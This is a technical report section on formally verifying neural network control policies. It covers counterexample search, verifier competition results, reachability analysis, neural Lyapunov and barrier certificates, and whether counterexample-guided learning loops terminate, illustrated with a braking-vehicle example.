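Bounds can rule out violations but don't directly produce examples of them. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN therefore also search for specific counterexamples, often with a *gradient attack*. The attack starts from some input, finds a small change that would bring the output closer to a violation, makes that change and repeats. Running the network on the resulting input shows whether it is a real violation. An SMT or mixed-integer solver gets its counterexample from the linear program, while dReal returns approximate values that may not be a real violation.

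A failed attack doesn't prove that a policy has no violations. Suppose an attack on the bumped policy starts at (4.9, 3) with a push of 1 and changes d in steps of 0.4. Reducing d reduces the next value of B, so the attack tries d = 4.5, 4.1, 3.7 and 3.3 and stops at 3, the smallest distance at which B is still non-negative. It finds no violation because it steps over the bump between 3.7 and 3.3. If it had started at d = 4.7, it would have landed on the bump at 3.5.

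VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, shows the same pattern on a large scale. One entry, SuperSimple, is a deliberately basic tool that runs a gradient attack and then computes linear bounds without splitting. In the main track it found 1,007 violations, compared with 1,182 for the winner, α,β-CROWN, but it proved only 544 properties, compared with the winner's 1,982. On 12 certificate checks for control systems, SuperSimple found all six violations but confirmed none of the six valid certificates. Another set of 60 problems includes violations hidden from gradient attacks. SuperSimple found none of them, and α,β-CROWN found 45.

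The verifier can also return a third answer, "unknown", usually because time ran out or the bounds stayed too loose. This doesn't make the policy any more or less likely to be safe. In the counterexample loop, the learner then gets neither a certificate nor a new training point, so the designer has to allow more time or train a certificate that is easier to check.

### One step or many

*Reachability analysis* checks a policy over multiple steps and, unlike the one-step checks described so far, doesn't need a certificate. It starts with the set of initial states, computes a set that contains every possible next state, and repeats this for a fixed number of steps. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the policy is safe for that many steps.

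The difficulty is that each set is usually larger than the true one, and the next step starts from the enlarged set. Suppose we follow the original policy 3 from (7, 0) and use the smallest possible box at every step:

| Step | Range of d | Range of v |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 to 7 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | 4 to 7 | 0 to 2 |
| 3 | 2 to 7 | 0 to 3 |
| 4 | 0 to 7 | 0 to 3 |
| 5 | −2 to 7 | 0 to 3 |

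The last box contains crashed states, although policy 3 never crashes. The box at step 2 includes (7, 2), in which the vehicle is moving at speed 2 but hasn't left its starting point. A box can't express that a fast vehicle must have travelled some distance, so it includes impossible states, and the next step adds their successors. By step 3, the box includes the losing state (2, 3).

Tools reduce this error by using shapes that preserve relationships between variables, or by splitting the set of initial states and following each part separately. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four such tools on systems controlled by neural networks. One of them, CROWN-Reach, split that set into 1,024 parts to verify a drone controller and took almost an hour. CORA, which uses curved sets called polynomial zonotopes, verified the same controller in 33 seconds.

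The error can still grow out of control. In a spacecraft docking problem, simulated runs looked stable, but CORA's computed set "explodes over time", and no tool has verified the full problem. Balancing a pole on a cart is difficult because the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a ten-second run requires 500 steps. CORA could verify it only after shrinking the range of each of the four starting variables to 40% of its original size, which leaves less than 3% of the original set of starting states.

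### What verifiers could handle in 2026

VNN-COMP 2026 had 24 benchmarks in its main track, up from 16 the year before, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Most of the problems concern a network without a system to control. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems (94%). Time limits were short, for example 20 seconds for a text classifier and 100 seconds for many image classifiers. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 with no wrong answers. Its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

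| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone stability | 275 | 6 | 80 | 100% |
| Certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 | 100% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Large image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |
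| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 61.5% |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. Some VGGNet16 problems change only one pixel, so the network's output can't vary much. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but they contain operations that are harder to bound, and the benchmark's designers removed the problems that a basic method could easily solve. One competitor, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. However, the designers had also removed the problems where an attack found a violation, so a wrong proof could easily go unnoticed.

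Verifying the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 neurons each, originally took anywhere from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The methods have since improved, and in 2026 three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

The certificate benchmarks most resemble the counterexample-guided loop in this report. Each network in the control-system set combines a policy, a model of the system and a certificate, and the verifier must check every state within fixed bounds. Three tools solved all 12 problems in this set. The drone problems were harder for most tools, even though their network has only 275 parameters. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80, but no other tool proved any.

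Verifiers can still follow a closed loop over many steps only for much smaller networks. The controllers in the 2026 ARCH-COMP comparison have at most about 1,000 neurons, and the systems have at most 12 state variables. CORA settled 21 of the 23 problems it attempted, including the pole problem with its reduced starting set. It verified 14 and found violations in seven. Sasaki and colleagues reused all 12 benchmarks from 2025, and the results changed little, although one tool was much faster than before.

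How a controller was trained can affect verification time more than its size does. Two controllers for the same robot navigation task had the same layout, but one was trained on single points and the other on sets of states. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and just over 2 seconds to verify the second.

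## What have neural versions of the loop proved so far?

Researchers have mostly used neural versions of the loop to check systems with two to nine state variables, although one method from November 2026 handled more than 13,000 for a special class of systems. In most of these results, the certificate is a neural network but the policy is not.

### Learning an energy function

Neural Lyapunov Control, the method of Chang and colleagues, set the pattern. It trains a controller together with a Lyapunov function V, which must be zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falling along every run. The learner samples states x1 to xN and minimises

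(1/N) · Σ [max(0, −V(xi)) + max(0, V̇(xi))] + V(0)²

where V̇ is the rate at which V changes as the system moves. Each term penalises one broken condition. The solver dReal then looks for counterexamples, which the learner adds to its samples. V is a small network of tanh neurons. The controller is usually just a linear function of the state, and it starts from a standard design that is accurate only near the target.

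The proof leaves out a small ball around the target. The method's four test systems were a pendulum, a vehicle following a path, a hovering fan-powered aircraft and a two-link robot arm:

| System | State variables | Learning time (s) | dReal time (s) | Radius of the excluded ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 25.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Path following | 2 | 36.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Ducted fan | 6 | 1,455 | 51 | 0.1 |
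| Two-link robot arm | 4 | 6,000 | 458 | 0.1 |

The paper gives no unit for the times, but they are presumably seconds. For the pendulum, the proof covers every state within a radius of 6, so the excluded ball hardly matters. For the robot arm, it covers a radius of only 0.5, and the ball's radius is a fifth of that. Chang and colleagues also relaxed the conditions slightly for the fan and the robot arm because dReal had numerical problems, so only the two systems with two state variables passed the original check.

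A loss of zero proves nothing by itself, and sampling is only one reason. Zhong, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *PolarNet* that V can have a second dip away from the target. If the system comes to rest there, V stops changing and the loss adds no penalty, but the system never reaches the target. They propose a type of network that can have only one dip.

### Stability is not safety

Neural Lyapunov Control proves stability, meaning that the system settles at its target. Stability is different from safety. Suppose the vehicle from the braking example is at the wall with speed 3, brakes fully and gets no push. If we take its speed as the energy, the energy falls from 3 to 1 to 0, as a stability proof would require, but the vehicle comes to rest at d = −1, on the wrong side of the wall. Conversely, a room whose temperature swings between 18 and 22 degrees forever may be safe, but it never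 settles.

The loop can check either stability or safety, because both depend on conditions, though different ones, on how a function changes from each state. A stability proof can also yield a safety proof if there is a level β for which the states with V ≤ β all lie in the verified region and include every initial state but no unsafe one. V can't rise to β from below, so no run leaves this set, and β − V is a barrier certificate. In continuous time, the excluded ball doesn't affect this argument as long as it lies well inside the set, since a run would have to cross the boundary to escape.

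In discrete time, the system could jump from inside the ball to far outside it in a single step. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (Wu, Kantaros and colleagues, 2023) deals with this by requiring V to fall by at least a fixed amount ζ in every step outside the ball. If V starts at 10 and ζ is 0.1, the system must enter the ball within 100 steps. The theorem also assumes a limit on how sharply V, the policy and the system's motion can vary, so a step from inside the ball can carry the system only a short distance, after which V has to fall again. If the ball is small enough, the system stays close to the target from then on.

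In this version, both the policy and V are neural networks. The verifier is a mixed-integer program that encloses the system's motion between piecewise-linear bounds. It is slow, so the loop first looks for counterexamples with a gradient attack and runs the full verifier only when the attack finds nothing. Wu and colleagues report that on path following their method was about ten times faster than earlier neural methods and proved stability over a region about ten times larger. However, the earlier methods were designed for continuous time, so the comparison tested them outside their intended setting. Wu and colleagues also report the first automatically found controllers with a stability proof for a pole on a cart and for PVTOL, a simplified model of an aircraft that takes off vertically.

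### Fossil

Fossil, released in 2021 and extended in 2024, turned the loop into a general software tool. According to Abate, whose group develops it, Fossil can learn certificates for stability, safety and combinations such as "reach the target and avoid the obstacle", and learn a controller at the same time. Abate's overview still lists scalable methods as an acute need. It also describes work that drops the SMT solver and uses the training samples to give a statistical guarantee, which is weaker than a proof.

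The most useful recent figures on Fossil come from competitors. Kranzlmüller and colleagues ran it on 13 safety problems with two to nine state variables, ten times each, with different random starting weights. Fossil found a valid certificate in 124 of the 130 runs. Its hardest problem, which had eight state variables, took an average of 47.7 seconds and 17 rounds of training and checking, and Fossil failed in two of the ten runs.

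The problem with nine state variables took 1.6 seconds. In all ten runs, the first candidate passed the check, so the loop never needed a counterexample. The same was true of three smaller problems from the same family. A problem with many state variables is therefore not always hard.

### Checking larger certificates

Vertovec and colleagues compared their linear bounds with dReal on identical networks, using an old consumer graphics card with 6 GB of memory.

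| Layers of the certificate network | Linear bounds | Regions examined | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1.7 s | 1,432 | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 5.8 s | 3,554 | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25.4 s | 25,446 | Timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 144.7 s | 9,142 | Timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 5.9 s | 4,608 | No result |
| 64, 64 | 2,147 s | 3,026,098 | No result |

Each row is a different system with two to four state variables, and every certificate passed verification over the whole region. Where both methods finished, linear bounds were more than 300 times faster. The largest network has 512 neurons and about 66,000 parameters, far more than the other certificates described here.

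The slowest case used one of the smallest networks, but the verifier had to split the state space into more than three million regions. Most of the splitting in these tests happened where the certificate or its safety condition was close to zero, because a loose bound is enough everywhere else.

These are control barrier functions, so they don't certify any particular trained policy. Four of the six systems have no control input. Vertovec and colleagues added the other two as new benchmarks to show that the method can handle control inputs.

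Training was a separate step in these experiments. The verifier can return counterexamples, so it could replace dReal inside a loop like Fossil's, but the paper doesn't test this.

### Turning the verifier's bound into the training loss

The methods so far train on individual states and then use a verifier to search the states between them. Kranzlmüller and colleagues instead use the verifier's bounds as the training loss.

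A certificate with one parameter shows how this changes the loop. Suppose the vehicle always brakes fully, and the learner tries functions of the form

B(d, v) = d − c·v

where c is the parameter. The hardest states are those on the edge of the marked set, where d = c·v, and the worst push is 1. For speeds of at least 1, the next value of B is then

c·v − (1 + c)·(v − 1) = 1 + c − v.

At the top speed of 3 this equals c − 2, so the certificate is valid if c is at least 2.

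Suppose the learner trains on samples with speeds of 1, 2 and 2.5. The penalty reaches zero at c = 1.5, and training stops. But at (4.5, 3), full braking leads to (2.5, 2), and B falls from 0 to −0.5. A separate verifier would have to find this state and return it to the learner.

If the loss instead uses the lowest value of B over all speeds from 1 to 3, the penalty is max(0, 2 − c). It stays positive until c reaches 2, and once it is zero, the certificate is proved without a separate verification step or counterexamples.

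For a real network the exact lowest value is too hard to compute, so the loss has to use a bound, and a loose bound can mislead the training. Suppose we bound the terms c·v and (1 + c)·(v − 1) separately. Over speeds from 1 to 3, this gives a lower bound of c − 2(1 + c) = −2 − c. The bound gets worse as c grows, so training would reduce c, which is the wrong direction. Splitting the speeds into smaller ranges and bounding each one separately helps:

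| Number of speed ranges | Value of c at which the penalty reaches zero |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Never |
| 4 | 4 |
| 20 | 2.22 |
| Exact bound | 2 |

With four ranges, training produces a valid certificate, but it covers far fewer states than it could. At speed 3, it requires a distance of 12 instead of 6.

In Kranzlmüller and colleagues' continuous-time method, the bounds for the third condition only have to cover the boundary B = 0, which moves whenever the weights change. So at every training step, their program splits the state space, discards the pieces that can't contain a zero of B, and bounds the direction of motion on the rest.

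The new method succeeded in all 130 runs on the 13 problems, with average times between 0.5 and 19 seconds. Fossil was faster on four of the 13, although the paper describes it as "consistently slower". On one of these, a system with an exponential term, Fossil took 0.1 seconds and the new method took 19. Two of the 13 problems are the authors' own, and they picked a suitable network for each problem before achieving the perfect score.

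Further tests on three of the problems show how much that choice matters. The networks were tiny, with no more than ten neurons in a layer:

| Problem | Linear function | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system, 4 state variables | 100% | 40–90% | 30–50% |
| Polynomial system, 3 state variables | 20–60% | 0–100% | 0–80% |
| Exponential system, 2 state variables | 0% | 0–60% | 0–90% |

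The percentages are success rates over ten runs, and the ranges cover four ways of splitting the state space. On the linear system, a linear certificate worked every time in about a second, while the deepest network usually failed. The extra layers only loosened the bounds. On the exponential system, a linear certificate never worked, and the deeper networks succeeded only when the program split the space finely enough. The designer has to find a network expressive enough to contain a certificate and simple enough to bound tightly.

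### Certificates that may dip

Another way to make the search easier is to accept more certificates. The k-inductive certificates of Wooding and colleagues may get worse for a few steps if they then recover. With the signs used in the braking example, the conditions are:

1. B is at least 0 in every initial state.
2. B is below −(k − 1)·ε in every unsafe state.
3. From any state where B ≥ −(k − 1)·ε, one step lowers B by at most ε.
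4. From any state where B ≥ 0, B is no lower after k steps than it was at the start.

A run starts with B at 0 or above, and by condition 4, B is at 0 or above again after every k steps. In between, B can fall at most k − 1 times, by no more than ε each time, so it never drops below −(k − 1)·ε. B is lower than that in every unsafe state, so the run never reaches one.

The vehicle that always brakes fully has such a certificate with c = 1, a value that the one-step condition rejects. Take

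B(d, v) = d − v − 2, with k = 3 and ε = 1.

From (5, 3), with a push of 1 in every step, the run is:

| Step | d | v | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The one-step check fails immediately because B drops below 0 although the vehicle is in no danger, but all four k-inductive conditions hold. A crashed vehicle has d < 0, so B is below −2. The largest drop in one step is 1, at speed 3. After three steps the vehicle has stopped, and it has travelled no farther than its original speed v, so B has recovered. Because of the safety margin of 2, the certificate doesn't mark the state (3, 3) as safe, even though it is safe under full braking.

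Wooding and colleagues tested the idea on a two-variable system with sine, cosine and exponential terms, which they designed to be difficult. The certificate had one hidden layer of four neurons, with k = 2 and ε = 0.1. dReal found a counterexample to the first candidate. The learner added 20 points near it and retrained, and the second candidate passed. dReal then found that the same certificate violated the conventional one-step condition. This proves that more functions satisfy the relaxed conditions, though the system may still have a one-step certificate. A second system, with k = 3, took seven rounds.

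The verifier also had no equations for the system and used a model fitted to a single recorded run, starting from a list of six terms that might appear in the equations. Seven consecutive states give six transitions, which is enough to solve for six unknown coefficients per equation. The method recovers the equations exactly if the list contains every term in the true system and the measurements have no noise. Those are strong assumptions outside a simulation.

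### Thousands of state variables

*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, from November 2026, covers by far the largest systems. Its method requires a system to be *monotone*, meaning that raising any state variable or input never lowers any variable in the next state. Adding cars to one stretch of a motorway, for example, doesn't reduce the traffic on any other stretch. The method also requires that an unsafe state stays unsafe if any of its variables increases, as it does when "unsafe" means that traffic density has passed a limit.

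The vehicle under full braking is monotone if we record distance travelled instead of distance remaining. In the box of states with d between 4 and 5 and v between 1 and 2, the worst state is (4, 2), and a push of 1 takes it to (3, 1). Every other state in the box, under any push, ends up at least as far from the wall and no faster. The verifier can therefore cover the whole box with one simulated step, without using the vehicle's equations.

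The paper proves that a monotone system with unsafe states of this kind is safe if and only if it has a monotone certificate. The method therefore searches only networks that are monotone by design. As in set-based training, the loss includes every check the proof needs, so a loss of zero is a proof. If training gets stuck, the program refines the boxes and tries again.

| System | State variables | Simulator queries | Average time |
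|---|---|---|---|
| Predator–prey model | 2,000 | 2,301 | 62 s |
| Motorway traffic | 1,000 | 151,001 | 542 s |
| Oscillators, all connected | 9,000 | 9,007 | 396 s |
| Oscillators, connected like a power grid | 13,659 | 13,666 | 787 s |
| Ribosome flow (a model of protein production) | 1,000 | not compared here | 14,113 s |

The ribosome model took 18 times as long as the power-grid model, although it has less than a tenth as many state variables. The traffic certificate used k-induction with k = 50,000, which partly explains its large number of queries. For the 9,000 connected oscillators, the method trained both a controller and a certificate.

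The paper's two comparison methods failed on all the large systems, and on the predator–prey model they failed with only three variables. One of them, a counterexample-guided method, ran for 12 hours on the three-variable model without converging. Fossil's results on other systems with up to nine variables suggest that this failure is due as much to the particular problem and setup as to counterexample-guided methods in general.

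All the benchmarks are monotone, but many controlled systems are not. One example is the vehicle under Policy 3, the braking policy proved safe by hand earlier. At distance 5 with a push of 1, a vehicle at speed 1.5 brakes lightly and speeds up to 2, while a vehicle at speed 2 brakes fully and slows to 1. The faster vehicle ends up slower because the policy reacts to the danger, as a good policy should. According to the paper, any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but these benchmarks don't test how well the method works after that step.

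### What limits the largest cases

The entries in each row below are maximums and may come from different systems. Where a paper repeated each test ten times, the time is the longest ten-run average.

| Work | Most state variables | Largest certificate network | Longest search | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | 6 | Small tanh network | 6,458 s | Solver's numerical precision |
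| Vertovec and colleagues | 4 | 512 neurons in three layers | 2,147 s | Number of regions to check |
| Kranzlmüller and colleagues | 9 | Two small hidden layers | 440 s | Loose bounds on deeper networks |
| Wooding and colleagues | 2 | 4 neurons in one layer | 7 rounds | SMT solver, and a model fitted to noise-free data |
| *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* | 13,659 | Monotone by design | 14,113 s | Only monotone systems |

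No row combines many state variables, a large network and general dynamics. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of state variables, and monotonicity avoids this growth only by ruling out most of the ways variables can interact. Depth is a problem mainly when training on bounds, since Vertovec and colleagues could check a much larger network after training.

These proofs all concern equations or simulators, not physical machines, so they are only as accurate as those models, and a faster verifier wouldn't change that. They also provide little evidence about large learned policies. Wu and colleagues verified neural controllers, and the monotone method also involved training some, but Chang and colleagues mostly used linear controllers, and the certificates from Vertovec, Kranzlmüller and Wooding's groups involved no trained policy.

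## Does the loop still end when the learner is a neural network?

Fossil failed in six of its 130 runs, and another counterexample-guided method ran for 12 hours on a three-variable model without finding a certificate. More time might have helped, or the loop might have gone on forever, unlike on a finite system, where it can be very slow but always ends.

*Abstract Learning Frameworks for Synthesis* (Löding, Madhusudan and Neider, 2015) states the conditions behind this guarantee. The learner must be *consistent*, meaning each new candidate agrees with every counterexample so far. The verifier must make *progress*, meaning each counterexample rules out the candidate that caused it, and it must be *honest*, meaning no counterexample rules out a correct answer. The learner then never proposes the same candidate twice, so if there are finitely many candidates, it must either reach a correct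 one or find that none is left. If there are infinitely many, the same conditions guarantee an answer only in the limit, which may take infinitely many rounds.

A neural network doesn't change the verifier's side much, although a false alarm from dReal violates honesty because it counts against a correct certificate. The learner's side changes a lot because weights are real numbers, so there are infinitely many candidates. Computers store each weight in a fixed number of bits, which makes the number of candidates finite, but 1,000 32-bit weights still have 2^32,000 possible settings, too many for this to help in practice. Gradient training also doesn't guarantee consistency.

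### How an old counterexample comes back

Neider and Markgraf treat a counterexample as a hard constraint that every later proposal must satisfy, whereas neural training usually treats it as a soft constraint, one penalty in an average over many samples. Hsieh, Waga and Suenaga (2025) draw this distinction in *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis*, and list Fossil and Neural Lyapunov Control among the methods with no guarantee of termination.

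The one-parameter certificate B(d, v) = d − c·v shows what can go wrong. The vehicle always brakes fully, and the certificate is valid if c is at least 2. Suppose the learner proposes c = 1.5:

1. The verifier returns (4.5, 3). A push of 1 leads to (2.5, 2), where B = −0.5.
2. The learner penalises the negative value at (2.5, 2). Lowering c reduces this penalty, which reaches zero at c = 1.25.
3. The marked set is now larger and includes (3.75, 3). The verifier returns this state, because it leads to (1.75, 2), where B = −0.75.
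4. If training then raises c to 1.26, the set no longer includes (3.75, 3). But (4.5, 3) fails again, since B at its successor is −0.02.

With 998 other samples that cause no penalty, the average loss is now 0.00002. A training run that stops at 0.0001 would pass this candidate, c = 1.26, to the verifier, which could return (4.5, 3) again. A consistent learner could not have proposed 1.26, because the two counterexamples together rule out everything between 0.875 and 1.5. The first allows only values of c above 1.5 or up to 1.25, and the second allows only values above 1.25 or up to 0.875.

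Step 2 also shows the loss of generalisation. QbfWin removes a block of states only after a solver has proved that the disturbance can force an exit from every state in it. On the braking grid with twenty extra signals, its first counterexample correctly removed 2,097,152 states. A gradient step also changes B at many states, but without proof that the changes are right. In step 2, it moved c in the wrong direction and increased the worst violation. Wooding and colleagues added 20 training points around each counterexample, which makes the correction more likely to carry over to nearby states but doesn't guarantee it.

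Abate calls this pairing of an imprecise learner and a formal verifier "admittedly unintuitive", but reports that it works on many different problems. The verifier still checks the final answer, so an imprecise learner can't cause it to accept a wrong certificate and can only stop the loop from finishing.

### A careful learner can also run forever

Restoring consistency isn't enough to guarantee that the loop ends. Suppose speeds are whole numbers, distances are real numbers, and the learner already has the correct limits at speeds 0, 1 and 2. It only needs to find the smallest safe distance at speed 3, which is 3. Its current guess, m, starts at 2.

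Any state at speed 3 with a distance between m and 3 is a counterexample. Suppose the verifier always returns the one halfway between, and the learner moves its limit just past it:

| Round | Limit m | Counterexample | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 2.875 | 0.25 |
| 11 | 2.9990 | 2.9995 | 0.001 |

The learner fits every counterexample and never repeats a candidate, but it never reaches 3. With whole-number distances, it would have finished after one round. Löding and colleagues prove more generally that, for boxes whose corners are whole numbers, a learner that knows one point the box must contain will finish if it always proposes a largest box that fits the examples. The midpoint run shows that this doesn't carry over to real numbers.

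The midpoint is the worst violation by a natural measure. A state at distance d is inside the set by d − m, and its successor is outside by 3 − d. The smaller of these two numbers is largest when d is halfway between m and 3. A verifier that always returns the worst violation by this measure would therefore produce this endless run.

### Ending the loop by requiring a margin

If the learner must move its limit at least ε past each counterexample, the loop ends within about 1/ε rounds, because every counterexample is at or above the current limit and so each round raises the limit by at least ε. With ε = 0.1 and the midpoint verifier, the limit goes from 2 to 2.6, 2.9 and then 3.05, and the loop ends after this third correction.

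The final set leaves out the safe states between 3 and 3.05, which rarely matters. It does matter if the vehicle may start at (3, 3), because the only correct limit is then exactly 3. After the third counterexample, the learner's limit must be at least 3.05, but the initial state requires at most 3, so the learner would report failure although a valid certificate exists. That report is correct only if it means "there is no certificate with a margin of 0.1".

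The number of rounds also grows quickly with the number of parameters. If ten parameters each range from 0 to 1, a grid with a spacing of 0.1 has about ten billion points, and a learner that only avoids points near past failures may have to try about that many.

Hsieh and colleagues avoid this growth with a *cutting-plane* method. The learner tracks the region of parameter values it hasn't ruled out and proposes a point near its centre. Each counterexample removes everything on one side of a flat boundary, including the failed proposal. The loop ends with either a valid certificate or a proof that the set of correct parameter values contains no ball of radius γ, which is again a statement about margin. For ten parameters and γ = 0.1, the bound they use is about 96,500 proposals instead of ten billion.

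The method requires the correct parameter values to form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays in the set. This holds for the method's Lyapunov functions, which are sums of fixed terms with unknown coefficients, but generally not for neural network weights. Convexity can fail even for d − c·v, since the counterexample (4.5, 3) ruled out a range of values of c but left values on both sides of it.

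The stricter conventional condition closes the gap by requiring that B never decrease. The step from (4.5, 3) to (2.5, 2) then gives c ≥ 2 directly, so one counterexample is enough, but the condition also rules out every certificate that decreases harmlessly.

Hsieh and colleagues tested their method on systems with two and three state variables. They had no equations for the motion, only samples and a limit on how sharply the system can vary. The method needed a few thousand samples, in the best case less than 0.01% as many as an earlier method that spaced its samples evenly. The proofs cover stability but not safety.

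### Do some counterexamples work better than others?

In *Are There Good Mistakes?*, Jha and Seshia (2014) asked whether the choice of counterexample affects which problems CEGIS can solve. In their model, each candidate is a program that decides which natural numbers belong to a set, and there may be infinitely many candidates. The learner receives examples from the correct set along with the counterexamples. It succeeds if it settles on the correct program after finitely many rounds, even if it can't tell that it has finished.

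Getting the smallest counterexample from the verifier doesn't let the learner solve any additional problems. If the verifier returns 50, the learner can find the smallest counterexample itself by proposing the sets {0}, {1}, {2} and so on, up to {50}.

Restricting which counterexamples the verifier can return changes which problems the learner can solve. In *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, Jha and Seshia (2015) consider a verifier that finds only counterexamples below a fixed size, much as bounded model checking finds only short runs. The learner then can't distinguish between candidates that differ only above that size. They also consider a verifier whose counterexamples must be smaller than the largest correct example the learner has seen so far. This restriction only weakens a learner with unlimited memory, but if memory is limited, it makes some problems unsolvable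 and also makes others newly solvable, because the learner can use the restriction to reconstruct examples it no longer stores.

For finite families of candidates, the loop always ends, and the theorems concern how quickly. The number of counterexamples can't be lower than the *teaching dimension*, the number of examples a helpful teacher would need to single out any given candidate. None of these theorems covers gradient training, because they all assume a learner whose candidates are consistent with every example it has received.

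*A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) comes closer to the neural case by studying a loop that repairs a trained model. In each round, the learner finds weights that satisfy the requirement on all the counterexamples so far and keep an objective such as the training loss low. The counterexamples are hard constraints, so the learner is consistent. A verifier then returns either the worst violation or the first one it finds.

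| Model | Requirement | Verifier returns | Does the loop always end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, linear support vector machine, deep linear network | Linear, on a bounded region with flat sides | The worst violation | Yes |
| Linear classifier or a single ReLU neuron | Linear, on a box | The worst violation, at a corner of the box | Yes |
| Neural network | On a bounded region | The worst violation | Unknown |
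| Neural network | On an unbounded region | The worst violation | No |
| Any of these models | Any | Any violation | No |

The two positive results hold because the verifier can always find a worst violation at one of the finitely many corners of the input region. If the same corner comes up a second time, the learner already satisfies the constraint there, so no violation is left. In a network with several layers, the worst violation can be anywhere inside the region, and it can move whenever the weights change.

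The last row of the table holds even for a model with one weight. Suppose a number θ must be at least as large as every x between 0 and 1. The verifier may return 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and continue towards 1/2 without reaching it. The learner raises θ to match each value and never gets past 1/2, although θ must be at least 1. A verifier that returned the worst violation would have given x = 1 immediately.

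The braking example shows that the worst violation isn't always enough either, even on a bounded region. Consider this small network, in which only m can change:

max(0, d) + max(0, m + 3 − 2d) − 3

For distances from 0 to 7, its output is non-negative exactly when d is at most m or at least 3. In the first case the state is outside the set or on its edge, and in the second the state's successor is inside the set. If m starts at 2, the lowest output is −0.5, at d = 2.5. The smallest repair is to raise m to 2.5. The lowest output is then at d = 2.75, and the endless sequence of midpoints begins again. This doesn't settle the unknown case in the table, where the learner may change all the weights together.

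The theoretical weakness of ordinary verifiers didn't show up in practice. Boetius and colleagues repaired networks for recognising handwritten digits, avoiding aircraft collisions, predicting particle collisions and looking up database entries. Searching for the worst violation often reduced the number of rounds, but each search took longer. On the digit and aircraft networks, the verifier that stopped at the first violation was usually faster overall. A gradient attack found counterexamples for the digit network about ten times faster than that verifier, which was then needed mainly for the final rounds. Boetius and colleagues don't know why these loops end as reliably as they do.

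### What a failed run shows

QbfWin reports failure only when no controller exists. A neural learner that runs out of time usually produces only a positive loss or another counterexample, neither of which proves that no controller exists.

Suppose the vehicle starts at (5, 3), always brakes fully, and the learner again tries B(d, v) = d − c·v. The initial state requires c to be at most 5/3, but the certificate is valid only if c is at least 2, so no value works. A learner with hard constraints can detect this. If it always proposes the largest c still allowed, and the verifier picks states on the edge of the set, the upper limit on c falls from 1.67 to 1.5, 1.25, 0.88 and 0.31, and the fifth counterexample makes it negative. A negative c would put crashed states in the set, so the constraints now rule out every value.

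A gradient learner could instead minimise the sum of the two penalties, max(0, 3c − 5) + max(0, 2 − c). The minimum is 1/3, at c = 5/3, where training stops improving. This positive loss doesn't show whether the vehicle is safe. Here the vehicle is safe, as the earlier certificate with two ReLU neurons proves. If it started at (2, 3), where no controller can guarantee safety, the loss would also stop at a positive value, 4/3.

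At least four different problems can look the same to the designer:

| Cause | Braking example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| No controller is safe | The vehicle starts at (2, 3) | A run to a crash under the policy, then a proof that no other control helps |
| The certificate's form is too simple | Start at (5, 3) with d − c·v | Success with a larger network |
| Training is stuck | c stays near 1.26 | Success from different initial weights |
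| The bound is too loose | Bounding the terms separately over all speeds from 1 to 3 | Success after splitting the range |

The last three tests are informative only if they succeed. If a larger network also fails, it may still be too small, or it may be harder to train or to bound.

Boetius and colleagues tested repair methods on 100 linear regression models from database indexes and found that a tool can fail even when a repair exists. Since only the corners matter for these models, they wrote the entire repair problem as one *quadratic program*, a type of optimisation problem that a standard solver can solve exactly. This method finds a repair whenever one exists. Under the stricter of two error limits, it repaired 72 of the 100 models, while two counterexample-guided tools, SpecRepair and Ouroboros, repaired only 58 and 30. So 14 of SpecRepair's 42 failures, and 42 of Ouroboros's 70,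 were on models that could have been repaired.

### What the remedies cost

A designer can restore some of the guarantee by giving up flexibility or speed. One option is what Löding and colleagues call an *Occam learner*, which always proposes the simplest candidate that agrees with the counterexamples. If only finitely many candidates are at least as simple as any given one, the loop must reach a correct answer whenever one exists. Neider and Topcu's search for the smallest automaton works this way.

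For networks, one could round the weights and biases to 8 bits and try small networks before large ones. The loop would then find a valid network if any rounded network is valid. But even a network with two inputs, four hidden neurons and one output has 17 weights and biases, which gives 2^136 candidates. If no rounded network is valid, the search never ends, because there is always a larger network to try.

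| Remedy | What it gives | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Require a margin, with a consistent learner | A limit on the number of rounds | Certificates with too little room |
| Use a certificate that is linear in its parameters, with cutting planes | An answer, or a proof that little room exists | The flexibility of a neural network |
| Round the weights and try small networks first | An eventual answer if a rounded network is valid | Any realistic limit on time, and reports of impossibility |
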